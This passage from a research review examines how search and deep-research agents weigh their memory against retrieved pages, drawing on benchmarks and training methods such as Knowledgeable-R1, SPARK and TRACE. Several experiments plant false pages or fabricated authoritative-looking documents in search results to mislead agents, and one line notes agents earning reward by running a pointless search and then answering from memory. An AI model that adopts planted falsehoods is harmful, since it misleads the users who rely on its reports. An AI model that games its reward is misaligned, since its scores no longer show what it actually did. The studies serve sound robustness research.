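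In most of these episodes, the agent kept a wrong answer without opening the page that would have corrected it, much like the unchecked answers that Phukan and colleagues observed. In the ten Qwen3.5 episodes that ended in the mistake, the page appeared in the agent's search results eight times, and the agent opened it only three times. In the 21 Nemotron episodes, the agent never found the page. The final answers resemble stubborn override, but the search records suggest that the agents often hadn't seen the correcting evidence. The records don't prove that they saw nothing relevant, because an agent can also pick up evidence from previews or other pages.

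A smaller experiment, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, tested what would help. In one version the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results. In another they gave the agent the decisive passage at the start, and in a third a neutral passage, for comparison. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
| --- | --- | --- |
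| Right page listed first, compared with ordinary search | +22.0 | +10.0 |
| Decisive passage given, compared with right page listed first | +34.7 | +18.0 |
| Decisive passage given, compared with neutral passage given | +51.0 | +22.4 |

Listing the page first helped less than one might expect, and for Nemotron the gain could be due to chance (95% interval −4.1 to 25.0). In more than half of the episodes, the agent opened no decisive source even though its first list had one at the top. Similarly, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of right pages found by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 points (interval −5.0 to 6.0).

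Nemotron gained less than Qwen3.5 from the decisive passage partly because it often failed to stop. In 19 of 51 episodes, it used all 20 rounds with the passage already in its context, then returned an empty answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. With the same passages and search switched off, it was correct 89% of the time. A score that counts only correct answers would record the empty answers as failures to correct the mistake, although the agent had neither kept the mistake nor adopted another answer.

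Scoring errors can also produce a false effect. In a side test, a small model answered correctly all 400 times without a wrong hint and all 400 times with one, but the first count showed only 154 and 0 correct answers. The prompt had asked for a source marker after the answer, and the scoring program treated the marker as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often when it was given a wrong hint.

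### A false page among the results

*DRNoise* tests agents on 100 questions about business records. One asks for the supplier whose safety certification was valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. No record identifies the supplier outright, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certification dates and arrival times. It can do this with either of two separate sets of records, both of which lead to Brindle Components. The second run is identical except that the library also contains a short trade-press review praising Orison Fabrication for meeting both conditions.

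The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The last column covers only the tasks that a model solved without the false page:

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
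| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

These rates measure over-deference to a false page that contradicts other documents rather than the model's memory. Brindle Components exists only in the benchmark's records, so no model could have learned about its shipments in pre-training, and the correct answers came from documents. A model that already knew the answer might resist the false page better, since it wouldn't first have to assemble the answer from half a dozen records.

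The experiment shows how little the agents checked. With the false page present, GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. In the run the researchers analyzed in detail, it switched to the false answer on 68 of the 81 tasks it had solved. It had retrieved at least one true record in all 68, but a complete set in only 10.

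When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the records together with the false page, it got 91 of 100 tasks right, including at least 59 of the 68 on which it had switched. So it could usually tell that the review was wrong when it had all the evidence it needed. But on a similar question about April shipments, an agent retrieved a record showing that a Rook Machining delivery due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06, retrieved it again two searches later, and still named Rook Machining as the punctual supplier.

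The false page also has an advantage because it states its answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer just as plainly, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, and its switching rate fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. A general reminder to verify the answer raised accuracy only to 28. An instruction to trust records over summaries raised it to 67, but that instruction more or less describes how the test misleads the model.

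*The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports a similar collapse in six frontier models after a single plausible false article appeared at the top of the results, again with hardly any extra searching. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the agent's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 at worst. Some of the switching in the other experiments may also come from a failure to check whether a page fits the question, rather than from misplaced trust in its author.

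### The same model before and after reward training

None of the experiments so far shows what reinforcement learning contributed. *EchoSpec* comes closer, because it tests both Search-R1 and the Qwen2.5-7B model it was trained from. The researchers added "echoes", short paraphrased pages that assert a false answer without support, to Search-R1's usual copy of Wikipedia and left the true source in place. Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 48% of the questions it had previously got right when there was one echo, and on 66% when there were eight. Both figures are four to five percentage points higher than those for Qwen2.5-7B.

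That gap is small, and the two models had different prompts, since only the untrained one had permission to abstain. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with an exact-match reward, and for this agent they split the results by whether it had found the true source. The figures are percentages:

| | Untrained, 1 echo | Trained, 1 echo | Untrained, 8 echoes | Trained, 8 echoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
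| Found the true source | 52.6 | 72.0 | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| Switched after finding it | 39.2 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Switched without finding it | 52.2 | 56.8 | 69.7 | 81.9 |

When the rows are combined, the overall switching rate with one echo fell from about 45% before reward training to 35% after it, but with eight echoes it rose from about 62% to 67%. The trained agent found the true source more often, which protected it against a single false page. When it missed the source, however, it accepted the false claim more readily than before, and with eight echoes it missed the source most of the time.

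The agents may follow false echoes so readily partly because they have lost the willingness to abstain, as described earlier. An agent that has seen only false claims and won't abstain has little else to answer with. Following echoes also helps when they are true. Eight echoes of the correct answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, depending on the agent.

These questions concern real people and places, unlike the supplier records, so the models could have remembered some of the answers. But the switching rates cover every question that an agent got right with search, whether or not it also knew the answer from memory. The rates therefore combine cases where a page conflicts with the agent's memory and cases where only the pages disagree.

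### Apparent authority in long reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false documents claim that the chemistry program Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

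Two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each ran with three models. Without false documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one false document available, 54.7% of reports reached it, and with three, 61.0% did. Adding more than three made no consistent difference.

Zhu and colleagues varied the document's apparent publisher and its style separately, while asking for writing of the same quality throughout. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table shows the share of misled reports, in percent. The rows on publishers use the style of a research paper, and the rows on style use a prestigious publisher:

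| Document | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestigious publisher | 61.0 | 54 |
| Mid-ranking publisher | 57.7 | 46 |
| Obscure publisher | 46.2 | 8 |
| Research paper | 61.0 | 54 |
| Blog | 53.0 | 41 |
| News article | 44.0 | 34 |
| Social media post | 37.5 | 28 |

All of these systems gave some weight to the source, and Gemini discounted obscure publishers heavily. Gemini received the false documents through an interface for the user's own files, which may have affected how it treated them. The open-source systems still endorsed nearly half of the false conclusions from obscure publishers. Looking like a paper helped a document more than its publisher's reputation did. This is worrying because anyone can imitate the format.

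*DRNoise* found a similar pattern for the least reputable source. GPT-5.4 adopted a false claim 54.3% of the time from an anonymous forum post, 84.0% from a trade review and 82.7% from an official audit report. The forum post also hedged its claim, so its wording may partly explain the lower figure. In these experiments, the agents seem to trust the least reputable sources less but distinguish only weakly, or not at all, among the rest.

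Memory plays an uncertain part in these reports. A model can't remember the true facts about a keyword that someone made up for the experiment. At best it can notice that it has never heard of it, which is weak evidence against software newer than its training data. The models could have checked, though. Five models with search tools had judged every one of the false documents to be misleading, and three of those five are the same models that later wrote the misled reports. (That agreement was a condition for including a document, so it doesn't measure how well the models detect false documents in general.)

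Reports were also more likely to adopt the false documents' conclusion when the documents appeared later. The share rose from 40.5% when they appeared in the first search to 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before writing. An agent that sees a false document early may still find something that contradicts it.

### Why the same agents look stubborn and credulous

The experiments differ in where the wrong answer stands and in what the agent has to do to find the evidence against it:

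| Experiment | Wrong answer | Evidence against it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed mistake, complete evidence | In the conversation | Already in context | Mostly corrected, except by Nemotron |
| Replayed mistake, with search | In the conversation | On a page the agent must find and open | More episodes end in the mistake |
| *DRNoise*, with search | On a retrieved page | In several records the agent must find | The agent usually adopts it |
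| *DRNoise*, all records supplied | On a supplied page | Already in context | GPT-5.4 resists it on 91 of 100 tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues | In a retrieved document | Elsewhere, if the agent looks | More than half of reports adopt it |

The agent may be making much the same error in the second and third rows. In both, its context already contains a complete answer, the evidence against that answer takes more work to reach, and the agent stops too soon or opens the wrong pages. The error looks like stubbornness in the second row, where the answer came from the agent's own earlier turn, and like credulity in the third, where it came from a page. Most of the errors disappear in the first and fourth rows, where the agent doesn't have to find the evidence.

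Insufficient searching can't be the whole explanation, because some models weigh badly what they have already read. Even when given the right answer, Nemotron repeated a confidently stated mistake in 27.5% of its responses. The agents in *EchoSpec* still switched 25% to 40% of the time after retrieving the true source.

On this account, an answer the model remembers but hasn't stated has the least influence, because it appears in neither the dialogue nor a retrieved page. That would fit the evidence-blocked test in *LiveBrowseComp*, where models that could often answer from memory rarely gave those answers after a fruitless search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) is also consistent with this. It compares agents on 366 BrowseComp-Plus questions where some of them found the key document and others didn't. Those that found it were right 73.8%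 of the time, and those that missed it 2.2%. Either the agents didn't know these answers or they didn't use what they knew. Either way, BrowseComp-Plus is poorly suited to studying over-deference, which requires a correct memory.

The software around a model can also affect the results. Nemotron gave its replayed mistake as its final answer in 21 of 100 episodes in the larger search experiment and in 0 of 25 in the smaller one. The smaller experiment used different questions, turned off the model's extended reasoning and allowed shorter outputs. In 68% of its episodes, the model gave no readable answer, so those episodes could not count as repeating the mistake.

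Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observe that the earlier studies of conflicts in agents do not control how strong the model's prior belief is or compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. *EchoSpec* now compares a model before and after training, but does not limit the comparison to questions the model could answer from memory.

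## Training agents on deliberate conflicts

Ordinary search training probably gives an agent few wrong pages on questions it could have answered from memory. Researchers can add such conflicts on purpose, but what a model learns from them depends on whether the reward favors the document or the model's memory. If the reward always favors the document, the model learns to defer to documents. If it favors each source some of the time, the model can earn more reward by learning when to trust each one, though it might just shift its general preference from one source to the other. A drop in how often the model accepts wrong documents is therefore weak evidence of better judgment on its own, because the model may also be rejecting correct documents more often.

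### Rewarding the document every time

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, set out to make models more deferential. They call a model trustworthy if it answers from the supplied context and disregards what it remembers. They swapped the answers in passages from Natural Questions for other entities, as Longpre and colleagues had done. The main part of the reward depends on which answer the response contains:

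- the substituted answer and not the original: +α₀
- neither answer: −α₁
- the original answer: −α₀

Given the altered passage about the First World War, a model would gain α₀ for answering "Taiwan" and lose α₀ for answering "Germany". Every question creates a conflict for a model that knows the original answer, and the document's answer is always the one rewarded. The best strategy is therefore to always follow the document, and the model earns no extra reward by looking for signs of error.

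The rewarded behavior was also easy to find by sampling. Before training, Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose between the substituted answer, the original answer and "None of the above". Llama-2-7B gave the substituted and original answers almost equal probability. Vicuna-7B preferred the substituted answer but still gave the original a probability of about 0.25. Both answers would therefore appear often in sampled rollouts, whereas timely switches were rare in the puzzle experiments.

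The reward also includes penalties for drifting from the starting model and for collapsing into repetitive text. The paper offers a proof that these penalties don't change which policy is best. That seems too strong for the drift penalty, which generally pulls the best policy back towards the starting model.

Deferring to retrieved documents is a reasonable goal for an assistant that answers from a company's own manual, which is right by definition, but an agent on the open web can't assume that the documents it retrieves are right.

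### How Knowledgeable-R1 gives memory a chance to succeed

The method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, called Knowledgeable-R1, starts from the opposite worry. A model that nearly always follows its documents rarely produces the remembered answer while a document is in front of it, so GRPO has nothing to reward. Knowledgeable-R1 gets the remembered answer in another way:

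1. The model answers each question in 16 rollouts with the documents and 16 without them. Ordinary GRPO, for comparison, uses 32 rollouts with the documents.
2. An exact-match reward scores every answer.
3. The software takes each response written without documents and places it after the prompt that contains them. It then calculates how probable the model finds that response in its new position. The model writes nothing new in this step.
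4. If the response was right, training makes it more probable with the documents present.

The method calculates three kinds of advantage. The first compares responses written without documents with one another, which trains recall. The second does the same for responses written with documents, as in ordinary GRPO. The third pools both kinds to show whether the remembered or document-based answers did better on the question. The paper calls the first two "local" and the third "global". A document-based response gets the sum of its local and global advantages, and a transplanted memory response gets only the global one.

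Suppose the documents are wrong, all four document-based responses copy the error, and three of four memory responses are right. (These small groups are only for illustration.) The pool has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48:

| Response | Reward | Advantage in ordinary GRPO | Advantage in Knowledgeable-R1, with documents present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the documents, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
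| From memory, right | 1 | never sampled | +1.29 |
| From memory, wrong | 0 | never sampled | −0.77, reduced by a factor β |

The model learns nothing from this question under ordinary GRPO, whereas Knowledgeable-R1 trains it to prefer the remembered answer. In the earlier example of 50 such questions, about 7.5 groups contained a success. If the model is right 90% of the time when it answers from memory alone, nearly all 50 groups would contain one.

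The update is also closer to supervised training than to ordinary reinforcement learning. An outcome reward normally does very little to reinforce an answer that the model rarely samples. Here the model samples answers under an easier prompt, so the update can strongly reinforce a remembered answer even if that answer was very improbable when the document was in the prompt, though the method limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. Unlike in supervised training, the model supplies the example itself, so it can only learn to keep answers it can already recall.

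### The reduced penalty for wrong memories

Training documents are often helpful, so the transplanted memory responses score lower in many of these comparisons. To keep the model from learning to stop using its memory, the method multiplies these responses' negative advantages by a factor β between 0.01 and 1 and leaves positive advantages unchanged.

The software recalculates β for each batch as

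β = (S_doc − S₊) / S₋, kept between 0.01 and 1

where S_doc is the total advantage of the document-based responses, and S₊ and S₋ are the totals of the positive and negative advantages of the memory responses. Advantages in a pool add up to zero, so for complete groups this simplifies to β = 2S₊/|S₋| − 1. The penalty applies in full when memory does at least as well as the documents overall, and it almost vanishes once the memory responses' gains are half their losses or less.

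In one training run, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. The paper interprets this as a sign that the documents were quickly recognized as unreliable during training. The formula suggests the reverse, since β falls when answers based on documents do better than answers from memory. After β fell, the agent got full credit for a correct memory and almost no penalty for a wrong one.

This favors memory by design and would probably increase stubborn override. The document-based responses provide some protection because they still get a positive advantage when the documents are right and memory is wrong. Making these responses more probable makes the remembered answer less probable.

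### Results with wrong and right documents

The main tests use ConFiQA, a benchmark with correct and altered documents for each kind of question. One part has single-fact questions. The other two have questions that take several steps, and their altered documents change one step in one part and several steps in the other. For training, the researchers mixed correct and altered documents in equal numbers.

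The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the part with several altered steps, in percent:

| Method | Correct documents | Misleading documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only, no training | 24.7 | 25.8 |
| With documents, no training | 66.4 | 8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.7 | 21.1 |
| GRPO with documents | 77.4 | 19.7 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.5 | 37.3 |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored nearly twice as high as GRPO with misleading documents and about two points lower with correct ones. It was also the only method in the table that scored higher with misleading documents than the untrained model did with no documents. On single-fact questions, however, it scored 29.4% with misleading documents, below the untrained model's 32.3% with no documents.

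Some of the improvement comes from better recall. On the part with one altered step, the model could answer 25.9% of the misleading-document questions without any documents before training and 36.7% after it. It scored 43.9% on these questions when it had the altered documents, so they apparently helped. Their unaltered steps were still true, and a model could combine those with its memory. Accuracy with misleading documents therefore measures more than whether the model rejects them.

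The results also vary with model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Knowledgeable-R1 raised accuracy on misleading documents from GRPO's 15.1% to 28.6%, but accuracy on correct ones fell from 70.6% to 59.8%. The model seems to have rejected more of the correct documents as well as the misleading ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Knowledgeable-R1 barely differed from GRPO on misleading documents (33.1% compared with 31.7%) or correct ones (75.2% compared with 74.7%). GRPO already worked fairly well at this size, perhaps because a model with a better memory produces more successful rejections by itself.

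### Both kinds of conflict

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* also splits the results by whether the untrained model's closed-book answer was right. The next table does this for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in percent. (The paper labels these figures as the part with one altered step, but they match its results for the part with several.)

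| Version | Only memory right | Only document right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with documents | 46.5 | 72.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 with the full penalty for wrong memories | 52.2 | 72.7 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 without the global advantage for document-based responses | 66.9 | 71.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6 | 69.1 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 without the local advantage for document-based responses | 82.8 | 66.8 |

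Versions that were better at resisting wrong documents tended to be worse at using right ones, but the full method gained much more than it lost. Compared with GRPO, its accuracy was 33 points higher when only memory was right and three points lower when only the document was right. On single-fact questions, accuracy rose slightly in both cases, from 62.5% to 66.0% and from 72.0% to 73.1% respectively.

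A fixed preference for memory could not produce this pattern. If a model chose between memory and documents without regard to which was right, its shares of wrong answers in the two columns would add up to at least 1. They add up to 0.81 for GRPO and 0.51 for Knowledgeable-R1. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore distinguished the two cases much better than GRPO did, although better recall and the partly true documents probably helped.

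Most of the improvement on these questions came from rarely penalizing the model for a wrong memory. Restoring the full penalty caused the largest loss in these ablations, while the adaptive rule for β mattered much less. Average accuracy over correct and misleading documents was 56.4% with the adaptive rule, 56.0% with β fixed at 0.01, and 48.1% with β fixed at 1.

Developers can also change the balance between documents and memory. Doubling the weight on document-based responses gave scores of 78.0% with correct documents and 32.7% with misleading ones, both higher than GRPO's.

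It is less clear which cue the model learned. The training and test documents come from the same benchmark, so the model could have learned to recognize the typical errors in that benchmark's altered documents. Repeating the falsehood in more passages had little effect. Accuracy on the part of the benchmark with one altered step fell from 43.9% to 40.1% as the number of misleading passages rose from one to eight. Passages of a different kind, written by a different author, would be a harder test.

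### What happens when bad documents are rare

In the experiment most relevant to ordinary search training, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with 1%, 25% or 50% misleading documents and tested it on the part of ConFiQA with one altered step. The second and third columns are rough estimates calculated from the untrained model's closed-book accuracy on the test questions. The last two columns give accuracy with correct and misleading documents, respectively. All figures are percentages.

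| Misleading documents in training | Training questions where only the document is right | Training questions where only memory is right | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 0.3 | 73.6 / 14.3 | 72.1 / 17.3 |
| 25 | 54 | 6 | 74.9 / 20.0 | 73.8 / 29.3 |
| 50 | 36 | 13 | 77.6 / 26.9 | 75.1 / 43.9 |

Before training, the model scored 65.7% with correct documents and 13.5% with misleading ones. With 1% misleading documents, GRPO improved the first figure by eight points and left the second almost unchanged. On this evidence, training in which documents are almost always right didn't make the model noticeably more deferential. It left an already deferential model as it was. (If training also improved the model's recall, an unchanged score could hide a slight increase in deference.)

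The paper argues that Knowledgeable-R1's result in the first row reflects a decision boundary and not just the proportions in the training data. But the proportions clearly matter a great deal. The method's advantage over GRPO was 3 points with 1% misleading documents and 17 points with 50%, and in the first row it stayed well below the 25.9% that the untrained model scored with no documents. Supplying the remembered answer solves the problem of finding a success on each question, but the training data must still include questions on which memory should override the documents.

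Even the equal mix isn't balanced between the two kinds of conflict. A 7-billion-parameter model can't answer most of the questions from memory, so cases where only the document is right are almost three times as common as cases where only memory is right. For both methods, accuracy on correct documents was also higher when more of the documents were misleading. The design doesn't obviously explain this, and the differences are small enough that they could be chance variation between training runs.

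### Gates on a frozen model

In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) balanced the conflicts more directly. They meant nearly every training question to be a conflict between the model's memory and a passage. They asked the model each question five times without documents and kept the question if one answer came up at least three times. If that answer was right, they paired the question with a related passage that didn't contain it. If it was wrong, they paired the question with a passage that supported the correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, this gave 7,049 training questions where memory was right and 7,216 where it was wrong.

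SPARK leaves the model's own weights frozen. It adds a small gate to each feed-forward layer, to control how much stored knowledge contributes. At each token, the gate multiplies the layer's output by

α = 2 × sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the model's current internal state and w and b are the only values that training changes. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can turn a layer down to nothing or nearly double it. All gates start at exactly 1, which leaves the model as it was, and GRPO then adjusts them.

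The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as simple averages over six question sets. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

| Model | Only memory right | Only document right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 40.5 | 66.1 |
| Knowledgeable-R1, as re-run by Li and colleagues | 41.3 | 66.0 |
| SPARK | 52.0 | 66.1 |

SPARK improved on the first kind of conflict without getting worse at the second, which is what case-by-case weighing should produce. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, barely changed, going from 74.8 to 74.7.

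The wrong passages were often easy to reject, though. One question was which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage was about a different man, Peter Ford, who played for Port Vale and Stoke City. The passage doesn't answer the question, so this is hardly a knowledge conflict. Another question was who won Mexico's presidency in 2000. The supposedly wrong passage mentions the transfer of power that year and refers to the winner as "Fox", which makes the remembered answer, Vicente Fox, easier to keep. SPARK may have learned to fall back on memory when a passage lacks an answer, which is useful but different from learning to reject a fluent false answer.

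Li and colleagues also tested whether the gates behave differently in the two kinds of conflict. Using only the gate values, a simple classifier could rank a random pair of cases correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the gates carry some information about which source to trust, but not a lot. The comparison with the model before training means little, because all gates are equal at that point.

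The weak result for Knowledgeable-R1 does not clearly show a failure to replicate, because Li and colleagues changed the set-up. They used a newer model, a different kind of wrong passage, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Still, the method gained less than one point in their re-run where only memory was right, which suggests that its large gains on ConFiQA depend on the set-up.

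### Supervised training on debates

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TRACE that uses no reinforcement learning. The model under training first answers without documents, then debates its answer with the documents available. A stronger model criticizes its answers, and a third model decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The researchers then sort the questions by whether memory, the document or both supported the correct answer, and drop those where neither did.

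Supervised training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones from the debate less probable. Developers can adjust the weight of each group of questions to change the effective balance between memory and document without collecting new data.

A separate part of the training deals with unfinished answers. Models trained on conflicts sometimes wrote "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom", or "First" for "First Lady of the United States". Huang and colleagues gave more weight to the later words of an answer and penalized stopping early. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ConFiQA's three parts, in percent, in the order one altered step, several altered steps and single fact:

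| Method | Correct documents | Misleading documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 / 75.5 / 80.9 | 43.9 / 37.3 / 29.4 |
| TRACE without debate | 86.3 / 85.1 / 87.3 | 44.9 / 35.9 / 37.0 |
| TRACE without the training on complete answers | 83.0 / 86.0 / 85.9 | 42.6 / 38.7 / 32.1 |
| TRACE | 90.9 / 91.1 / 86.9 | 47.6 / 39.0 / 37.5 |

TRACE did better than Knowledgeable-R1 on both kinds of document, but much of its advantage on misleading documents disappears without the training on complete answers. An exact-match test counts an incomplete answer such as "Consor" as wrong even when the model chose the right source, so part of the apparent gain in resistance comes from more complete answers. The figures for Knowledgeable-R1 are identical to those in its own paper, so they apparently come from that paper rather than a new run under the same conditions.

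These results do limit how common stubborn override can be. On questions from the part with several altered steps, TRACE gave wrong answers 9.0% of the time when it had correct documents, while the untrained model's closed-book answers were wrong 75.3% of the time. Even if TRACE made every error by keeping a wrong memory, it did so in no more than 12% of the cases where memory was wrong. The results don't set a similar limit on over-deference. With misleading documents, 61% of answers were wrong, but memory was right on only about a quarter of the questions, so the errors could include most of the cases where memory was right or none of them.

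TRACE is supervised, so it doesn't depend on rare successes, but it needs a way to label the sources. Its results with Llama-3.1-8B were mostly similar, but it scored 50.2% on misleading documents with one altered step, below Knowledgeable-R1's 55.4%.

### Telling the model that there is a conflict

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train added components about 0.3% of its size. Their system computes three numbers for each question and passage: how closely the two match in topic, how factually consistent they are, and how likely the model is to answer correctly from memory. A small network converts these numbers into a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts only the network and the tokens.

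The system recognized conflicts better than the alternatives, with an F1 score of 84.3 compared with 79.1 for the next best, but recognizing a conflict doesn't determine which side is right. According to the paper's formulas, the first two numbers compare the passage with the question, which doesn't contain the model's remembered answer, so only the third number concerns memory. The model changed its remembered answer in about 42% of cases when the third number was below 0.3 and in 4% when it was above 0.7. Relying on the model's confidence in this way is sensible if that confidence is accurate, but it would also preserve outdated answers that the model is confident in.

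The published numbers cannot establish the effect on the two error rates. Llama-3-8B recovered from a wrong memory 69.2% of the time, up from 42.4%, so it apparently made fewer stubborn errors. In their summary, Ye and colleagues report that the rate at which misleading passages override a correct memory fell by 29.3 points. Their results table marks this measure as lower-is-better but shows it rising from 19.5 to 61.9, which they count as a success. The measure may actually be the rate of successful resistance, with the wrong label. If the label is right, the system made over-deference three times as common. Ye and colleagues also describe a drop in the measure after a change to their system as harmful, which fits the first explanation better.

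### Abstention as a third choice

When neither source is reliable, the best response may be to say so, but these training methods mostly discourage that. Zhang and colleagues penalize a response that contains neither source's answer. SPARK's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer in the right format, 1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0.5 for leaving the answer blank, so a guess in the right format always scores higher than a blank. TRACE removes the questions on which neither source is right.

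AWA-RL, a reinforcement learning method from July 2026, treats abstention as a third choice beside the two sources. The effect of such a choice depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −w. Answering pays on average only if the probability of being right exceeds

w / (1 + w)

With w = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with w = 3 it is 75%. In the earlier example where a reliable page raised B to 71%, the model should answer if w = 1 and abstain if w = 3. An exact-match reward corresponds to w = 0, which leaves no reason to abstain, as the agents in *EchoSpec* illustrate.

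Such a reward also produces a training signal in cases where a right-or-wrong score produces none. If three of four rollouts copy a false answer from a page and the fourth abstains, an exact-match reward gives all four a 0. With w = 1, the group's mean reward is −0.75, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. The model can then learn to abstain rather than copy the page's answer, even if no rollout produces the correct one.

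However, a model that abstained on every conflict would have over-deference and stubborn-override rates of 0% but would be useless on those questions. Evaluations of models that can abstain must therefore report the share of conflicts answered correctly alongside the error rates.

### Fictional material

Some developers instead invent every person, place and company in the training material, so the model cannot have learned the answers in pre-training and has to read the material to find them. MemGym replaces real entities in this way. Before the replacement, models could score between 0.70 and 0.85 without consulting the material. After it, they could score 0.113.

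This mostly stops a model from earning the full reward by running a pointless search and then answering from memory, the problem Cheng and colleagues pointed out.

But training on fictional material removes the conflicts, because the model has no memory of the subject, correct or incorrect, for a page to contradict. As long as the invented pages are consistent, the model loses no reward by always trusting them. Jin, Yoon and colleagues found that agents stopped searching when the search engine returned noise. This suggests that agents learn to neglect a source that never helps, which on a purely fictional corpus would be memory.

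Developers could plant contradictions among the invented pages, so that the model has to compare dates, sources and supporting records. This would teach it to choose between documents, which the supplier questions in *DRNoise* suggest agents badly need to practice. It would not teach the model when to trust its own memory over a page. For that, some of the training has to use real facts that the model knows, with documents that are sometimes wrong about them.

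### From supplied passages to search

None of the conflict-training methods described here lets the model search. Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE use passages that come with the benchmark, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues take theirs from the question set. Li and colleagues also use a retriever, as do Ye and colleagues, but it runs before the model starts to answer. IKEA and AdaSearch train agents that search over several rounds, but they only train them to decide when to search.

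Knowledgeable-R1 would need changes to work with a search agent. It compares remembered and document-based answers after the same prompt, whereas a search agent's rollouts each contain different queries and pages. A trainer could stop one rollout just before its final answer, insert the closed-book answer and score it against answers written from the same pages. Answers from memory could then earn reward in ordinary search training. The extra step would add to the method's overhead, which was already about 24% over GRPO with a single set of passages.

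Unlike a model that is given passages, a search agent can also look for more evidence. Rewarding it for keeping a correct memory could teach it to dismiss a suspicious page and stop, when one more search would have resolved the conflict. Stopping too early already seems to account for many of GPT-5.4's errors in *DRNoise*. To teach an agent to check, trainers would have to add false pages to the search index and leave the true source where the agent can find it. They would also need enough questions on which the agent's memory is right, and enough on which it is wrong, that neither always believing pages nor always rejecting them earns the full reward.
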